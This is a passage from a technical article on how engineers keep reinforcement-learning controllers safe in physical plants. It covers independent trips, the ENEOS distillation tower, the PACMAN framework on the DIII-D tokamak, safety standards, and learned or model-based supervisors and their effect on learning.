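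When the layers are independent, their chances of failure also multiply. If the policy would overfill the tank once a year and the trip fails one in every 100 times it is needed, the tank overflows about once in 100 years.

Engineers can estimate that "one in 100" without waiting for accidents. A trip usually fails through a hidden fault, such as a valve that has rusted open. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year and technicians test the trip every T years, a fault lasts on average for half the interval before a test finds it. The trip is therefore out of action for a fraction of the time of about

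> λT / 2

If a level switch develops undetected faults at a rate of λ = 0.02 per year and is tested every year, the average probability that it will fail when needed is λT/2 = 0.01, where T is the time between tests. Testing every six months halves that probability. A technician can test a level switch by raising the float, but a neural network has no comparable test, because nobody knows which of its possible inputs lead to a dangerous action.

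Multiplying the layers' failure rates works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the trip uses the same level sensor as the policy, and a stuck sensor causes 5% of the policy's failures. The trip misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 5.95% in total. The tank now overflows about once in 17 years instead of once in 100. Most of the overflows come from the shared sensor, so testing the shutoff valve more often would hardly help.

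### A distillation tower in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has run a learned policy inside layers like these since 2022. Its Yokkaichi plant produces butadiene by distilling it from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators at one purification tower adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible, since steam has to supply the rest.

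The staff had tried to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control (model-based methods such as MPC), but sudden changes in the weather kept upsetting the tower. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa users' conference in 2026 that the company had looked for such a task and did not want to replace conventional control where it worked. RL was used here as a fallback, but the companies do not describe the model behind the earlier attempt, so a better planner might also have succeeded.

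The learning algorithm came from Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. They had developed it in 2018 to learn from relatively few trials, and had tried it on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulated chemical plant. The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020 and gave the policy control in stages:

1. The team built a simulator of the tower and trained the policy on it.
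2. Engineers ran the policy on past operating data and checked what it would have done when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data, and experienced operators judged its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the policy went back for more training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the valve settings they accepted into the DCS.
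4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy set the valves itself. It ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification.

Accounts differ on how the team built the simulator in the first stage. Control Global says the team used actual plant data, while Yokogawa (2022) describes a plant model generated from design information and mentions operating data only for checking the finished policy. Either way, the team had a model of the tower good enough to train a policy, and the policy never explored on the real plant.

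In the third stage, operators filter the policy's recommendations, so the tower stays in states they consider normal. If the policy's own actions would slowly push the tower into unusual states, the engineers may find out only when the policy takes control.

The older protections therefore stayed active in the fourth stage, and in Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited what the policy could do, and the DCS kept its alarms and interlocks. The plant also had safety instrumented systems and emergency shutdown equipment, and the team had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could stop the policy at any time and return to normal DCS operation.

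Operators may hesitate to use the stop button. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it, but asking for permission could take too long in an emergency, and an automatic trip avoids that delay.

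After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and ran for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C and the composition of the feed changed daily. The policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff hope to narrow that to 2%. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. By 2026, the system had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems caused by the model.

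ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa say the policy uses 40% less steam than manual control did. The baseline is the steam operators previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the plant uses. According to the staff, those operators could not work both valves at once, so the figure doesn't show how the policy would compare with a well-tuned planner. All of these figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sells the technology and sponsored Control Global's coverage.

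### What the operating hours can show

By the 3/n rule, 840 hours without a failure give 95% confidence only that failures occur less often than about once every 280 hours, or 12 days. Four years of uninterrupted running would be about 35,000 hours, which would improve the bound to one failure every 16 months. The plant actually ran for fewer hours because it shut down for maintenance.

The policy may also have changed during that time, which would weaken the bound. Yokogawa's interview with the staff mentions a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown, but its 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. The staff were also working on a further version at the time of the interview.

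Independent layers make such a weak bound acceptable. Suppose the policy fails once every 16 months, the worst rate consistent with four years without a failure, and an independent trip misses one in 100 of those failures. The combined rate is then one accident in about 133 years. Showing that the policy alone meets that rate would take 400 years of operation without a failure.

The ENEOS record supports the first half of that calculation much better than the second. ENEOS and Yokogawa do not report how often the fixed limits took effect, or whether an interlock ever had to stop an action the policy had started. They describe impure butadiene and wasted steam as the consequences of poor control of this tower. The staff would like to use the method next in the polymerisation plant, where the butadiene becomes rubber, but they expect that to be difficult. Polymerisation releases heat, so the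 protective layers there would matter much more.

### Millisecond decisions in a fusion device

A tokamak is a fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (Hale, 2026) reports that detailed plasma simulations take days or months to run, and that even a focused human operator needs seconds to respond. Researchers know much of the physics but cannot compute it fast enough to respond to an instability.

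Researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) and Princeton University built a framework called PACMAN to run fast learned models on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Their own account is Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. Each cycle has four stages:

1. The input stage collects measurements and checks them for errors. For example, it looks for data that are too old and for temperatures that are not above zero.
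2. The models estimate the state of the plasma or predict what it is about to do. If the data a model needs are faulty, it does not run.
3. The controllers turn the models' results into commands, such as a change in heating power. A controller with a faulty input sends no command.
4. The output stage looks for conflicts. If two controllers send different commands to the same device, it passes on neither and informs the operators. It then cuts every remaining command to a fixed minimum and maximum.

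The final limits cover the gas valves, heating beams, microwave power, microwave mirror angles and the currents in certain magnetic coils. *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that users set the minimums and maximums.

These limits protect the hardware more than the plasma. Suppose the maximum microwave power is 3 MW. A faulty policy that requests 50 MW gets 3 MW, and the equipment survives. But if it requests 2 MW when the plasma can tolerate only 1 MW, the output stage lets the request through. A supervisor built around a safe set would block that action, but it would have to predict the plasma's response within milliseconds, and the detailed simulations are too slow for that.

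The output stage is part of the same software as the learned models, so on its own it would not meet the process engineers' standard of independence. However, PACMAN sends its commands to lower-level programs, which convert them into instructions for the hardware and already enforce many of the same limits. For example, one of these programs can reject a request for too much total beam power.

In the RL experiment, a policy controlled the power of the microwaves and of beams of fast atoms, some aimed at the centre of the plasma and others off-centre. Its goals were to make the plasma's pressure, measured relative to what the magnetic field can hold, follow a target and to create internal transport barriers, which are layers inside the plasma that slow the escape of heat. The researchers trained the policy in a simulator called RAPTOR before the experiment. One neural network assessed the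 barriers and chose which of three others would set the heating. The four networks together took 0.8 milliseconds, well within the 50-millisecond cycle.

Rothstein and colleagues call this "full ML control" because the policy alone set the commands, within the hardware limits. They present recordings from one plasma shot but leave the detailed results to a separate paper. The experiment therefore shows that a policy trained in simulation can run the heating systems of a real tokamak, but not how reliably it can do so.

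PACMAN also has a controller that uses a form of MPC, so it does not depend on RL. A neural network compresses the measured profiles of the plasma into about ten numbers that behave roughly linearly, and a solver then finds the best heating and gas commands within 10 milliseconds. This controller steered the rotation and density of the real plasma accurately across 33 points. The team could therefore still use planning, even though the full simulations were slow, by fitting a faster model.

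The framework makes it easy to change the learned parts. Installing the first model took months and the second a couple of days, and Andrew Rothstein told Hale that the team could now retrain a model and install a new version within a week. At that pace, no version collects many hours of experience, so limits that stay the same across versions are the only part of the system with a long record.

### Rules for protection and for learned safety functions

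The main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants is IEC 61511, whose second edition dates from 2016, with an amendment in 2017. It requires engineers to keep the safety system separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault in one cannot compromise the other, unless the control system itself meets the standard. Engineers may assume that a protective function in the ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, and this limit would apply to a learned policy running there. They may assume a much larger reduction from a safety instrumented system. At safety integrity level 2, for example, such a system fails on fewer than one in 100 demands, which reduces risk by a factor of more than 100.

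The standard's parent, IEC 61508, covers functional safety in general. The software part of its 2010 edition lists the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity level 2 and above.

ISO and IEC addressed machine learning more directly in the technical report TR 5469 of January 2024, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to guard equipment that an AI controls. The ENEOS tower is an example of the second. A more demanding successor, the technical specification TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025.

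At DIII-D, protection against tearing modes depends on one of PACMAN's learned models, so a wrong prediction weakens that protection. A tearing mode is an instability that damages the plasma's confinement. Conventional controllers can detect one only after it has started, but the model predicts it about 200 milliseconds in advance. When the predicted probability passes 10%, a fixed rule redirects one microwave source to stabilise the plasma, and at 20% it redirects a second.

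ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard for aircraft, describes a design based on the same principle as Simplex. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended the method to aircraft systems more generally.

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. A learned policy that performs no safety function falls outside this category, so manufacturers have a practical reason to keep learning out of the protective layer. The wording is unclear about whether networks that stop learning before they go on sale are covered. The regulation is aimed more at machines such as robots and presses than at distillation towers.

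Japan's economy ministry has guidelines on judging the reliability of AI in plant safety. Two people behind the Yokkaichi trial, one from each company, had served on the committee that wrote them.

These documents make it much harder to use a learned component to protect the plant, but none of them bans a learned policy from the ordinary control layer.

### The cost of coarse trips

Critics point out that simple trips stop production. Two needless one-day shutdowns a year reduce annual output by about 0.5%, and shutting down and restarting a plant also carries risks. Needless shutdowns may become more common with a learned policy, because the most profitable operating point is often close to a limit and a good optimiser will run the plant there.

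Faulty sensors cause some needless trips, and engineers can reduce these with voting. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being stuck at a low reading when the level is dangerous, and a 1% chance of reading falsely high when it is not. With three sensors and a rule that any two must agree, the trip fails only if at least two are wrong in the same way. The probability is

> 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

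Both kinds of error become about 30 times rarer than with one sensor. This again assumes that the sensors fail independently, which may not be true of three identical sensors in the same dirty pipe.

Other trips are correct but avoidable, because the policy could have backed away from the limit earlier. Plants deal with these by spacing out the limits. The policy's permitted range ends first, the alarm comes next, and the trip acts only if both have failed.

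A predictive supervisor can also operate within the limits of a separate trip. When disturbances in the earlier tank were larger than its supervisor assumed, the supervisor allowed an action that led to an overflow. A separate trip at 98 cm would have stopped the inflow before the tank overflowed. In normal operation, the supervisor keeps the policy away from the trip, so production rarely stops. The critics' objection that trips are coarse is therefore a good reason to add a supervisor, but a weak reason to remove the trip.

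### Processes with no safe stop

Shutting the inlet makes a tank safe, but some plants have no equally simple way to reach a safe state. An aircraft is still in the air after its engines are switched off. In a chemical reactor where unreacted material has built up, closing the feed does not stop the reaction, so the cooling has to continue. A nuclear reactor also keeps producing heat after shutdown.

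PACMAN has this difficulty too. When data are missing or commands conflict, it sends nothing, which is a sensible default for protecting equipment. But Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that future versions could run a prepared sequence that shuts the plasma down gradually. PACMAN is also too slow for some events, such as a vertical movement of the plasma that can develop in less than a millisecond, so separate, faster controllers have to handle those.

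In such cases, the independent layer has to be a controller instead of a switch. The Boeing 777's secondary flight controls and the F-16's automatic pull-up, both described earlier, work this way. The backup should still be separate, with its own sensors and computer where possible. Such a controller is much harder to build than a trip, because engineers have to show that it can recover from every state in which it might take over, and that the monitor will switch to it early enough.

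The process engineers' case for independent protection is weaker for aircraft and plasmas, where it would be most useful. A float switch and a fast valve protect a tank even if nobody can predict how the rest of the process behaves. Protecting an aircraft or a plasma requires a model of the recovery itself, including how the plant responds near its limits, where engineers usually have the least data.

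## Where the supervisor's model comes from when the planner has none

Engineers turn to RL when they cannot derive a usable model of the plant, but a supervisor needs a model that covers everything the plant might do in order to give a hard guarantee. If the engineers had such a model, they could presumably have planned with it.

Sometimes engineers have a model that the planner can't use, because the equations take too long to solve or the simulator supplies no derivatives. They can then run the calculations in advance and build a simpler model for the supervisor from the results. In other cases they have no reliable model, because nobody knows the equations or the equations are wrong by an unknown amount. Engineers can then give the supervisor a much cruder model than a planner needs, let it learn from data, or rely on fixed limits on measured quantities.

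### A crude model with error bounds

A supervisor can use a much cruder model than a planner, as with the overflowing tank, because it only has to rule out failures, not find the best action. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the model's error bounds must cover what the engineers don't know about the system as well as random disturbances.

Engineers can fit those bounds to measurements. A model is reachset conformant if, for every starting state and sequence of actions, the range of outputs it predicts contains every output the plant can produce. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, give a general method for fitting such models. For the tank, suppose engineers know that the next level is h + q + d, where h is the level and q is the net inflow, but they do not know how large the disturbance d can be. They assume that it lies between 0 and some number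 w, and look for w as follows:

1. They record test cases, each with a starting level, a sequence of inflow settings and the measured levels. In one run, the tank starts at 50 cm with q = 2 for three minutes, and the readings are 52.4, 55.1 and 57.3 cm.
2. They compute what the model predicts without any disturbance, which is 52, 54 and 56 cm. The errors are 0.4, 1.1 and 1.3 cm.
3. They compute the reachable levels. After k minutes, the level can be anywhere from the prediction to kw above it. All three readings fall within this range if w ≥ 0.4, 2w ≥ 1.1 and 3w ≥ 1.3, so the smallest suitable w is 0.55.
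4. They repeat this for every run and keep the smallest w that works for all of them.

In the second minute of this run, the level rose 0.7 cm more than the model predicted, which a disturbance of at most 0.55 cm cannot explain. Reachset conformance allows this because each reading only has to lie within the range for its time. But the tank supervisor makes a new prediction from every reading, so engineers should also treat every reading as the start of a new test case. The run that starts at 52.4 cm then raises w to 0.7.

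With more variables, the problem is to make the reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every measurement inside them. If engineers know the equations and lack only the error bounds, this is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Lützow and Althoff also cover equations with unknown parameters and models built entirely from data. Those versions are harder to solve, and the search may settle on bounds wider than necessary. Lützow and Althoff tested the approach on simulated systems and on data from a real vehicle.

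Only the outputs that matter for safety have to conform, so engineers can choose the model's internal structure freely (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021, *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*). The paper also describes an older method that assumes the size of the disturbances and searches for the one true set of parameters. On real robot arms, that method often found no parameters that fitted all the data, and its developers excluded outliers. A safety model has to keep the outliers, because a rare surge may overfill the tank.

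Engineers can check conformance only on the runs they have recorded. If they have 99 runs and the next one takes place under the same conditions, the chance that it requires a larger w than all the others is at most 1 in 100. But a policy that is still learning creates new conditions. If every recorded run had an inflow of 4 or less, engineers can infer little from those runs about an inflow of 8.

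Engineers can add a margin to the bounds, but wide bounds leave the policy few actions. The bounds are most trustworthy where physics also limits the error. For example, no policy can make the tank fill faster than its pumps deliver, whatever the recorded runs looked like. The supervisor can also compare each reading with its predicted range and switch to the backup controller if a reading falls outside it. By then the model has been wrong once, so this helps only if there is still time to recover.

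### Learning from examples of failure

If engineers cannot write down even a crude model, the supervisor can learn which actions are dangerous. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the task between two learned components. A safety critic estimates the chance of a future failure, and a recovery policy takes over when that estimate is too high. The critic learns in much the same way as Q-learning:

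> Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the next states s′ and the actions a′ taken there. If Q_risk for the proposed action exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead. RL trains the recovery policy to make Q_risk as low as possible.

On one simulated navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ_risk = 0.8 and ε = 0.3. With these settings, a collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a value of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and triggers a takeover, while one six steps away has a value of 0.26 and does not. If the collision has a probability of 50%, the takeover happens only when it is two steps away. A robot that needs ten steps to stop would therefore still collide, even if the critic were perfect.

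The critic needs examples of failure, so Thananjeyan and colleagues collected some beforehand. In most tasks, they did this by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where an arm had to lift one block without toppling the others, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps contained a violation. For a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, 649 of 6,000 steps did. On the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, and at the same rate these would include about 18 violations.

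With this preparation, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the physical robot. In more than 95% of the violations that still occurred on the block task, the recovery policy was already in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the policy failed to prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when violations occurred, which means that the critic had not detected the danger.

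Results can also vary widely between supervisors trained in the same way. In a cart-pole test in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), one learned safety policy allowed no mistakes over three training runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. Each time, the safety policy had taken over before the mistake, but too late to keep the pole from falling. Just before a typical failure, several critics gave very different estimates, probably because the safety policy had little practice in those states.

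Training the critic to overestimate danger reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves a bound on the probability of failure throughout training, but in its experiments failures still occurred when the permitted probability was zero, mainly because the neural network was inaccurate early in training.

It is acceptable for a laboratory robot to topple a few hundred blocks so that a critic can learn from the failures, but not for a chemical reactor to have that many runaways. A critic that has never observed a runaway has no data to learn from.

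### Expanding a region known to be safe

Another way to learn is to start from settings that engineers already know are safe and extend them gradually. Many of these methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. The margin is narrow near past measurements and widens farther away.

Suppose a batch reactor must stay below 110 °C and has run safely at feed rates of up to 50%. For a feed rate of 55%, the Gaussian process predicts a peak temperature of 95 °C, give or take 4 °C, so the supervisor allows it. For 60%, it predicts 101 °C, give or take 12 °C, and the supervisor blocks it because the peak could reach 113 °C. After some batches at 55%, the prediction for 60% becomes 102 °C, give or take 5 °C, so the supervisor now allows that rate too.

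In principle, the supervisor can learn without the reactor ever overheating. But the margins are valid only if the peak temperature changes smoothly with the feed rate, and engineers have to assume in advance how quickly it changes. If a second reaction starts abruptly at a feed rate of 58%, the data from 55% may show no sign of it. Krasowski and colleagues classify methods that extend a safe region from experience as probabilistic because unsafe actions can occasionally go undetected.

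Gaussian processes also become slow with large datasets. In the standard version, ten times as many measurements require about a thousand times as much computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that Gaussian processes allow rigorous predictions of the reachable states, but uses neural networks because they handle large datasets and complicated plants better.

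### Failing inside a learned model

A supervisor can also practise on a model that it has learned from data, so that most of the failures are simulated. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Dyna-SAuR, after the Dyna algorithm described earlier. It repeats four steps:

1. The program trains seven neural networks on recorded data to predict the plant's next state. Where their predictions disagree, it treats the model as unreliable.
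2. It trains a supervisor by RL inside this model. The supervisor earns 1 point for every step on which the simulated plant is safe and the model reliable. If either condition fails, it loses 100 points and the run ends.
3. It trains the control policy, both in the model and on the real plant, with the supervisor correcting its actions.
4. It adds the new measurements to the data. The reliable region grows, and the next supervisor can allow more.

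The supervisor treats leaving the reliable region as a failure, so it needs no information about what lies beyond it. Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart-pole that had to reach a goal near the end of its track, and on a simulated two-legged walker. The cart-pole failed at most once in each of the ten training runs. On both tasks, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the alternatives, which included PPO with the Lagrangian method.

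These counts leave out the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. The cart-pole needed 30,000 steps and the walker 4,000,000. At one step per minute, that would take about three weeks for the cart-pole and more than seven and a half years for the walker. During this phase, a stabilising controller chose every other action, and the rest were random. They designed the cart-pole's controller with a standard method that itself uses a linear model of the plant. Logs from another controller could replace this data if they cover enough different actions.

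Eisele and colleagues checked Dyna-SAuR's one-step cart-pole predictions within the region it treated as reliable, and all of them were accurate. They did not report the same check for the walker, where the reliable region also grew less.

Frauenknecht and colleagues put the same kind of neural model into a predictive safety filter, which searches for an escape plan before each action. Every state in the plan must lie where the networks agree. The filter also needs an initial controller that keeps the plant safe while collecting the first data. In theory, the predicted ranges contain every possible outcome, and 100,000 simulated cart-pole runs stayed inside them. The learning experiments used a simplified version that loses this guarantee but still had fewer violations than an earlier neural filter, especially on the cart-pole and a simulated drone. According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing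 Where is Useful* (2026), the earlier filter did not treat the model's uncertainty carefully enough.

Both methods can work with few real failures because engineers describe failure with a formula. For example, the cart-pole fails if the cart moves more than 4.8 units from the centre or the pole tilts by more than 0.42 radians. The model only has to predict when the cart-pole will cross those limits, and doesn't need examples of failure to do this.

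Some failures have no such formula. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained supervisors for robot arms that work from camera images. One arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, and another had to throw a tomato into a bin. They trained the supervisors inside a learned model, but the supervisors first had to learn to recognise a failure.

| Supervisor and task | Data supplied beforehand | Failures in those data |
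|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL, simulated blocks | 20,000 steps | 363 steps |
| Recovery RL, real surgical robot | 6,000 steps | 649 steps |
| Cao and Bansal, simulated arm | 3,000 runs | 1,286 runs |
| Cao and Bansal, real arm | 500 runs | 150 runs |
| Dyna-SAuR, cart-pole | 30,000 steps | Left out of the failure count |
| Dyna-SAuR, walker | 4,000,000 steps | Left out of the failure count |

### Limits on measured quantities

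Engineers can avoid most of the modelling by setting fixed limits by hand, as ENEOS Materials did for its distillation tower. Like the trips described earlier, these limits require little knowledge of the plant and no examples of failure.

Such limits can miss hazards that depend on a combination of quantities. Suppose a reactor's feed may not exceed 90% and its cooling valve must be at least 30% open, but the reactor stays cool only if the valve opening is at least the feed minus 40 percentage points. With the feed at 90% and the valve at 30%, both limits are satisfied and the reactor overheats. Lowering the feed limit to 70% prevents this, but it also rules out higher feed rates when the valve is fully open. A joint limit on feed and cooling would allow those rates, but engineers can write one only if they know how the two are related, and that knowledge is already a small model.

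Slow hazards are also easy to miss. A temperature limit gives no warning while unreacted material builds up in a reactor. Engineers can set a limit on the build-up itself by comparing how much reactant has gone in with how much heat has come out, but they need to know how much heat each kilogram of reactant releases.

In other cases the limit is on the right quantity but acts too late. Eisele and colleagues' walker fails if its body rises above 1.2 m, and once it is in the air, no action can stop its rise. If its body is at 1.1 m at take-off, an upward speed above about 1.4 m/s will carry it over the limit. A useful rule would therefore have to restrict upward speed at take-off, which requires some knowledge of gravity but not of how to walk.

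### What each kind of knowledge allows

The strength of the guarantee depends much more on what engineers know about the hazard than on what they know about the rest of the plant.

| What engineers know about the hazard | Suitable supervisor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Its fastest possible development, and an action that stops it in time | Hand-set limit or trip | Hard, if the equipment works and the assumed speed is right |
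| Approximate dynamics, with errors that physics limits | Shield or predictive filter with a conformant model | Hard within the error bounds |
| Approximate dynamics, with error bounds from tests alone | The same | Hard on paper, but only as reliable as the tests |
| A safe starting region and a smooth response around it | Gaussian process | Probabilistic, if the smoothness assumption is right |
| A formula for failure and plenty of data, but no error bounds | Supervisor trained inside a learned model | None in the versions tested during learning, though failures were rare |
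| Only examples of failure | Safety critic and recovery policy | Usually none in practice |
| Nothing, because nobody has recognised the hazard | None | None |

A plant can appear in several rows. A reactor might have a hard limit on its level, a conformant model for its normal heating, and only a learned warning for foam, which is hard to model. Each guarantee then covers only one hazard.

RL is therefore compatible with a hard guarantee when the part of the plant that nobody can model doesn't cause accidents. The distillation tower at ENEOS is close to this case. The weather made the tower hard to run efficiently, but alarms and shutdown systems could protect it without predicting the weather.

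### When the unknown dynamics are the hazard

The puzzle remains when the unpredictable behaviour is also what makes the plant dangerous. Cao and Bansal gave a simple example in which a simulated car had to avoid obstacles. The supervisors were trained on normal ground, but in the test the car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. One existing supervisor used disagreement between neural networks to detect unfamiliar situations. The networks had all learned from the same data and their predictions still agreed, so the supervisor did not flag the zone as unfamiliar and the car crashed.

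Cao and Bansal's own supervisor compares each prediction with what the cameras then show. It draws a region around the next predicted state, large enough to cover a chosen share of past errors, and judges the action by the most dangerous state in that region. The share changes after every step. If α is the fraction of errors the region may miss, then

> new α = α + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last error fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. Starting from α = 0.2, one miss lowers α to 0.16, so the next region covers 84% of past errors instead of 80%. A preset maximum keeps the region from growing without limit.

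In the slippery zone, the prediction errors rose at once and the supervisor steered away in time. Cao and Bansal also ran 480 tests on the real arm. When the supervisors received outdated camera images, the new method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative. On the simulated arm, though, the supervisor that relied on disagreement between networks had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but it often stalled.

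Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the errors fall outside the region, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee safety. Their method also reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. The car had a few steps between the first wrong prediction and the obstacle, but on some plants the first wrong prediction may come only when the accident happens.

Suppose a reactor has never run above 100 °C, and an unknown side reaction starts at 130 °C and releases heat faster than the cooling can remove it. The recorded runs give no error bounds for that temperature. A Gaussian process would assume that the reactor behaves at 130 °C much as it does at 100 °C, with a wider margin of error. A safety critic would need examples of runaway reactions to learn from. A supervisor trained inside a learned model would avoid 130 °C because the model has no data there, but a temperature limit of 105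 °C would have the same effect. Both protect the reactor unless something else, such as a failed cooling pump, pushes the temperature out of the familiar range. In that case, neither the model nor the limit can show whether the backup controller can bring it back down.

Chemists can often fill this gap by deliberately causing the runaway with a few grams of material in a strong, insulated laboratory vessel. The test shows at what temperature the reaction starts and how much heat it releases, which may be enough for a crude model. The vessel needs insulation because it loses heat much faster for its volume than a large tank, and could otherwise stay cool under conditions in which the tank would run away. If no such test is possible, operators have to keep the plant within the range that the data cover, without learning whether it could run better outside that range.

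## What a supervisor does to learning and performance

A supervisor that keeps a plant safe may still make the policy worse at its job. It rules out some profitable actions, and it sometimes sends the plant a different action from the one the learner chose, which could distort learning. Oh and colleagues argue that a good enough supervisor need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach, though they acknowledge that many researchers regard the restricted actions and distorted learning as a necessary trade-off for safety.

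### The supervisor as part of the plant

Their argument treats the supervisor as part of the plant instead of part of the controller. In state s the learner proposes an action a, the supervisor executes σ(s, a), and the learner observes the result as if a had caused it. A perfect supervisor meets two conditions everywhere in the largest possible safe set:

> σ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is
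>
> σ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

Here an action is safe if it cannot take the plant out of that set. The theorem states that the best policy for the supervised plant, run with the same supervisor, earns as much as the best policy that never risks a failure. The proof compares two equations for V(s), the highest expected discounted reward from state s:

> supervised plant: V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, σ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]
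>
> best safe policy: V(s) = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

1. Every proposal leads to a safe action, so the first maximum cannot be larger than the second.
2. The learner can obtain any safe action by proposing it, so the first maximum cannot be smaller either.
3. The two equations are therefore the same. With a discount factor below 1 and bounded rewards, they have only one solution, so the two values are equal.
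4. The learned policy and the supervisor together choose the same actions on the real plant as they did in training, so they earn this value.

In the overflowing tank at 88 cm, the supervisor approves inflows from 4 to 5. If each step's reward were the inflow, proposals of 4, 5 and 6 would yield rewards of 4, 5 and 5 under projection, and 4, 5 and 4 under replacement. The highest reward is 5 either way, the most any safe policy could get in that step.

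The supervised plant is an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm proven to converge on MDPs also converges here, as long as it still explores enough. The proof doesn't establish how long convergence takes.

The theorem also compares the learner only with other safe policies. In the earlier batch reactor example, the hotter setting earned 10 more per batch than the cooler one but sometimes caused a runaway. A supervisor would forbid the hotter setting, so the plant would earn 10 less per batch, as it would with any other method that ruled out runaways.

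### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per method. In the first task, a car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a wall. In the second, it had to drive fast around a circle inside square walls. They trained the policies with SAC under two kinds of supervisor, which shared a learned fallback policy. One used a learned safety value to judge each action. The other simulated the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and approved it only if the car could safely slow almost to a stop.

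The simulating supervisor allowed no violations in 100,000 steps of training on the goal task or 150,000 on the circle task. The value-based supervisor allowed some, but fewer than CPO or unsupervised SAC. On the goal task, all the methods eventually earned about the same reward, though CPO needed much more training. On the circle task, the policy trained with the simulating supervisor learned fastest and earned the most reward, probably because driving fast near a wall leads to many crashes without a supervisor, so the supervised learner spent more of its time on useful driving.

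The violation counts exclude the supervisor's preparation, in which the fallback policy trained for two million steps, 20 times as many as the policy on the goal task. The experiments also don't directly test the theorem, because neither supervisor was perfect and the best safe policy's reward is unknown. They do show that supervision can leave performance intact on a plant that is safe whenever it stops.

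### When the safe set is too small

A perfect supervisor needs the largest safe set, which engineers can compute only for small plants. With a smaller set, the proof still holds if the supervisor never changes and doesn't alter the actions it approves, but the proof then shows only that the learner can match the best policy this supervisor permits.

For example, the Gaussian-process supervisor in the previous section initially allowed a reactor feed rate of 55% and blocked 60%. If 60% is safe and output is proportional to feed, the best supervised policy produces about 8% less than the best safe policy, however long it trains.

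A supervisor can also make a task impossible. A robot 60 cm wide can pass through an 80 cm doorway if the supervisor requires 5 cm of clearance on each side, but not if it requires 15 cm.

Engineers can enlarge the safe set as they collect data, but the theorem assumes a fixed supervisor. Each change effectively gives the learner a different plant to control, so the policy may need more training to benefit from the larger set.

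### A benchmark of the three interventions

The theorem covers both replacement and projection, but they can differ in how well a policy learns in practice. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking, all using the same safe set, on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. The researchers tested each method with TD3, SAC, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and two versions of PPO, with ten training runs per configuration.

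No supervised run violated a limit, while the unsupervised learners kept violating limits even after their rewards had levelled off. The supervised learners also started with higher rewards and converged about as fast or faster. On the quadrotor, replacement had the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions.

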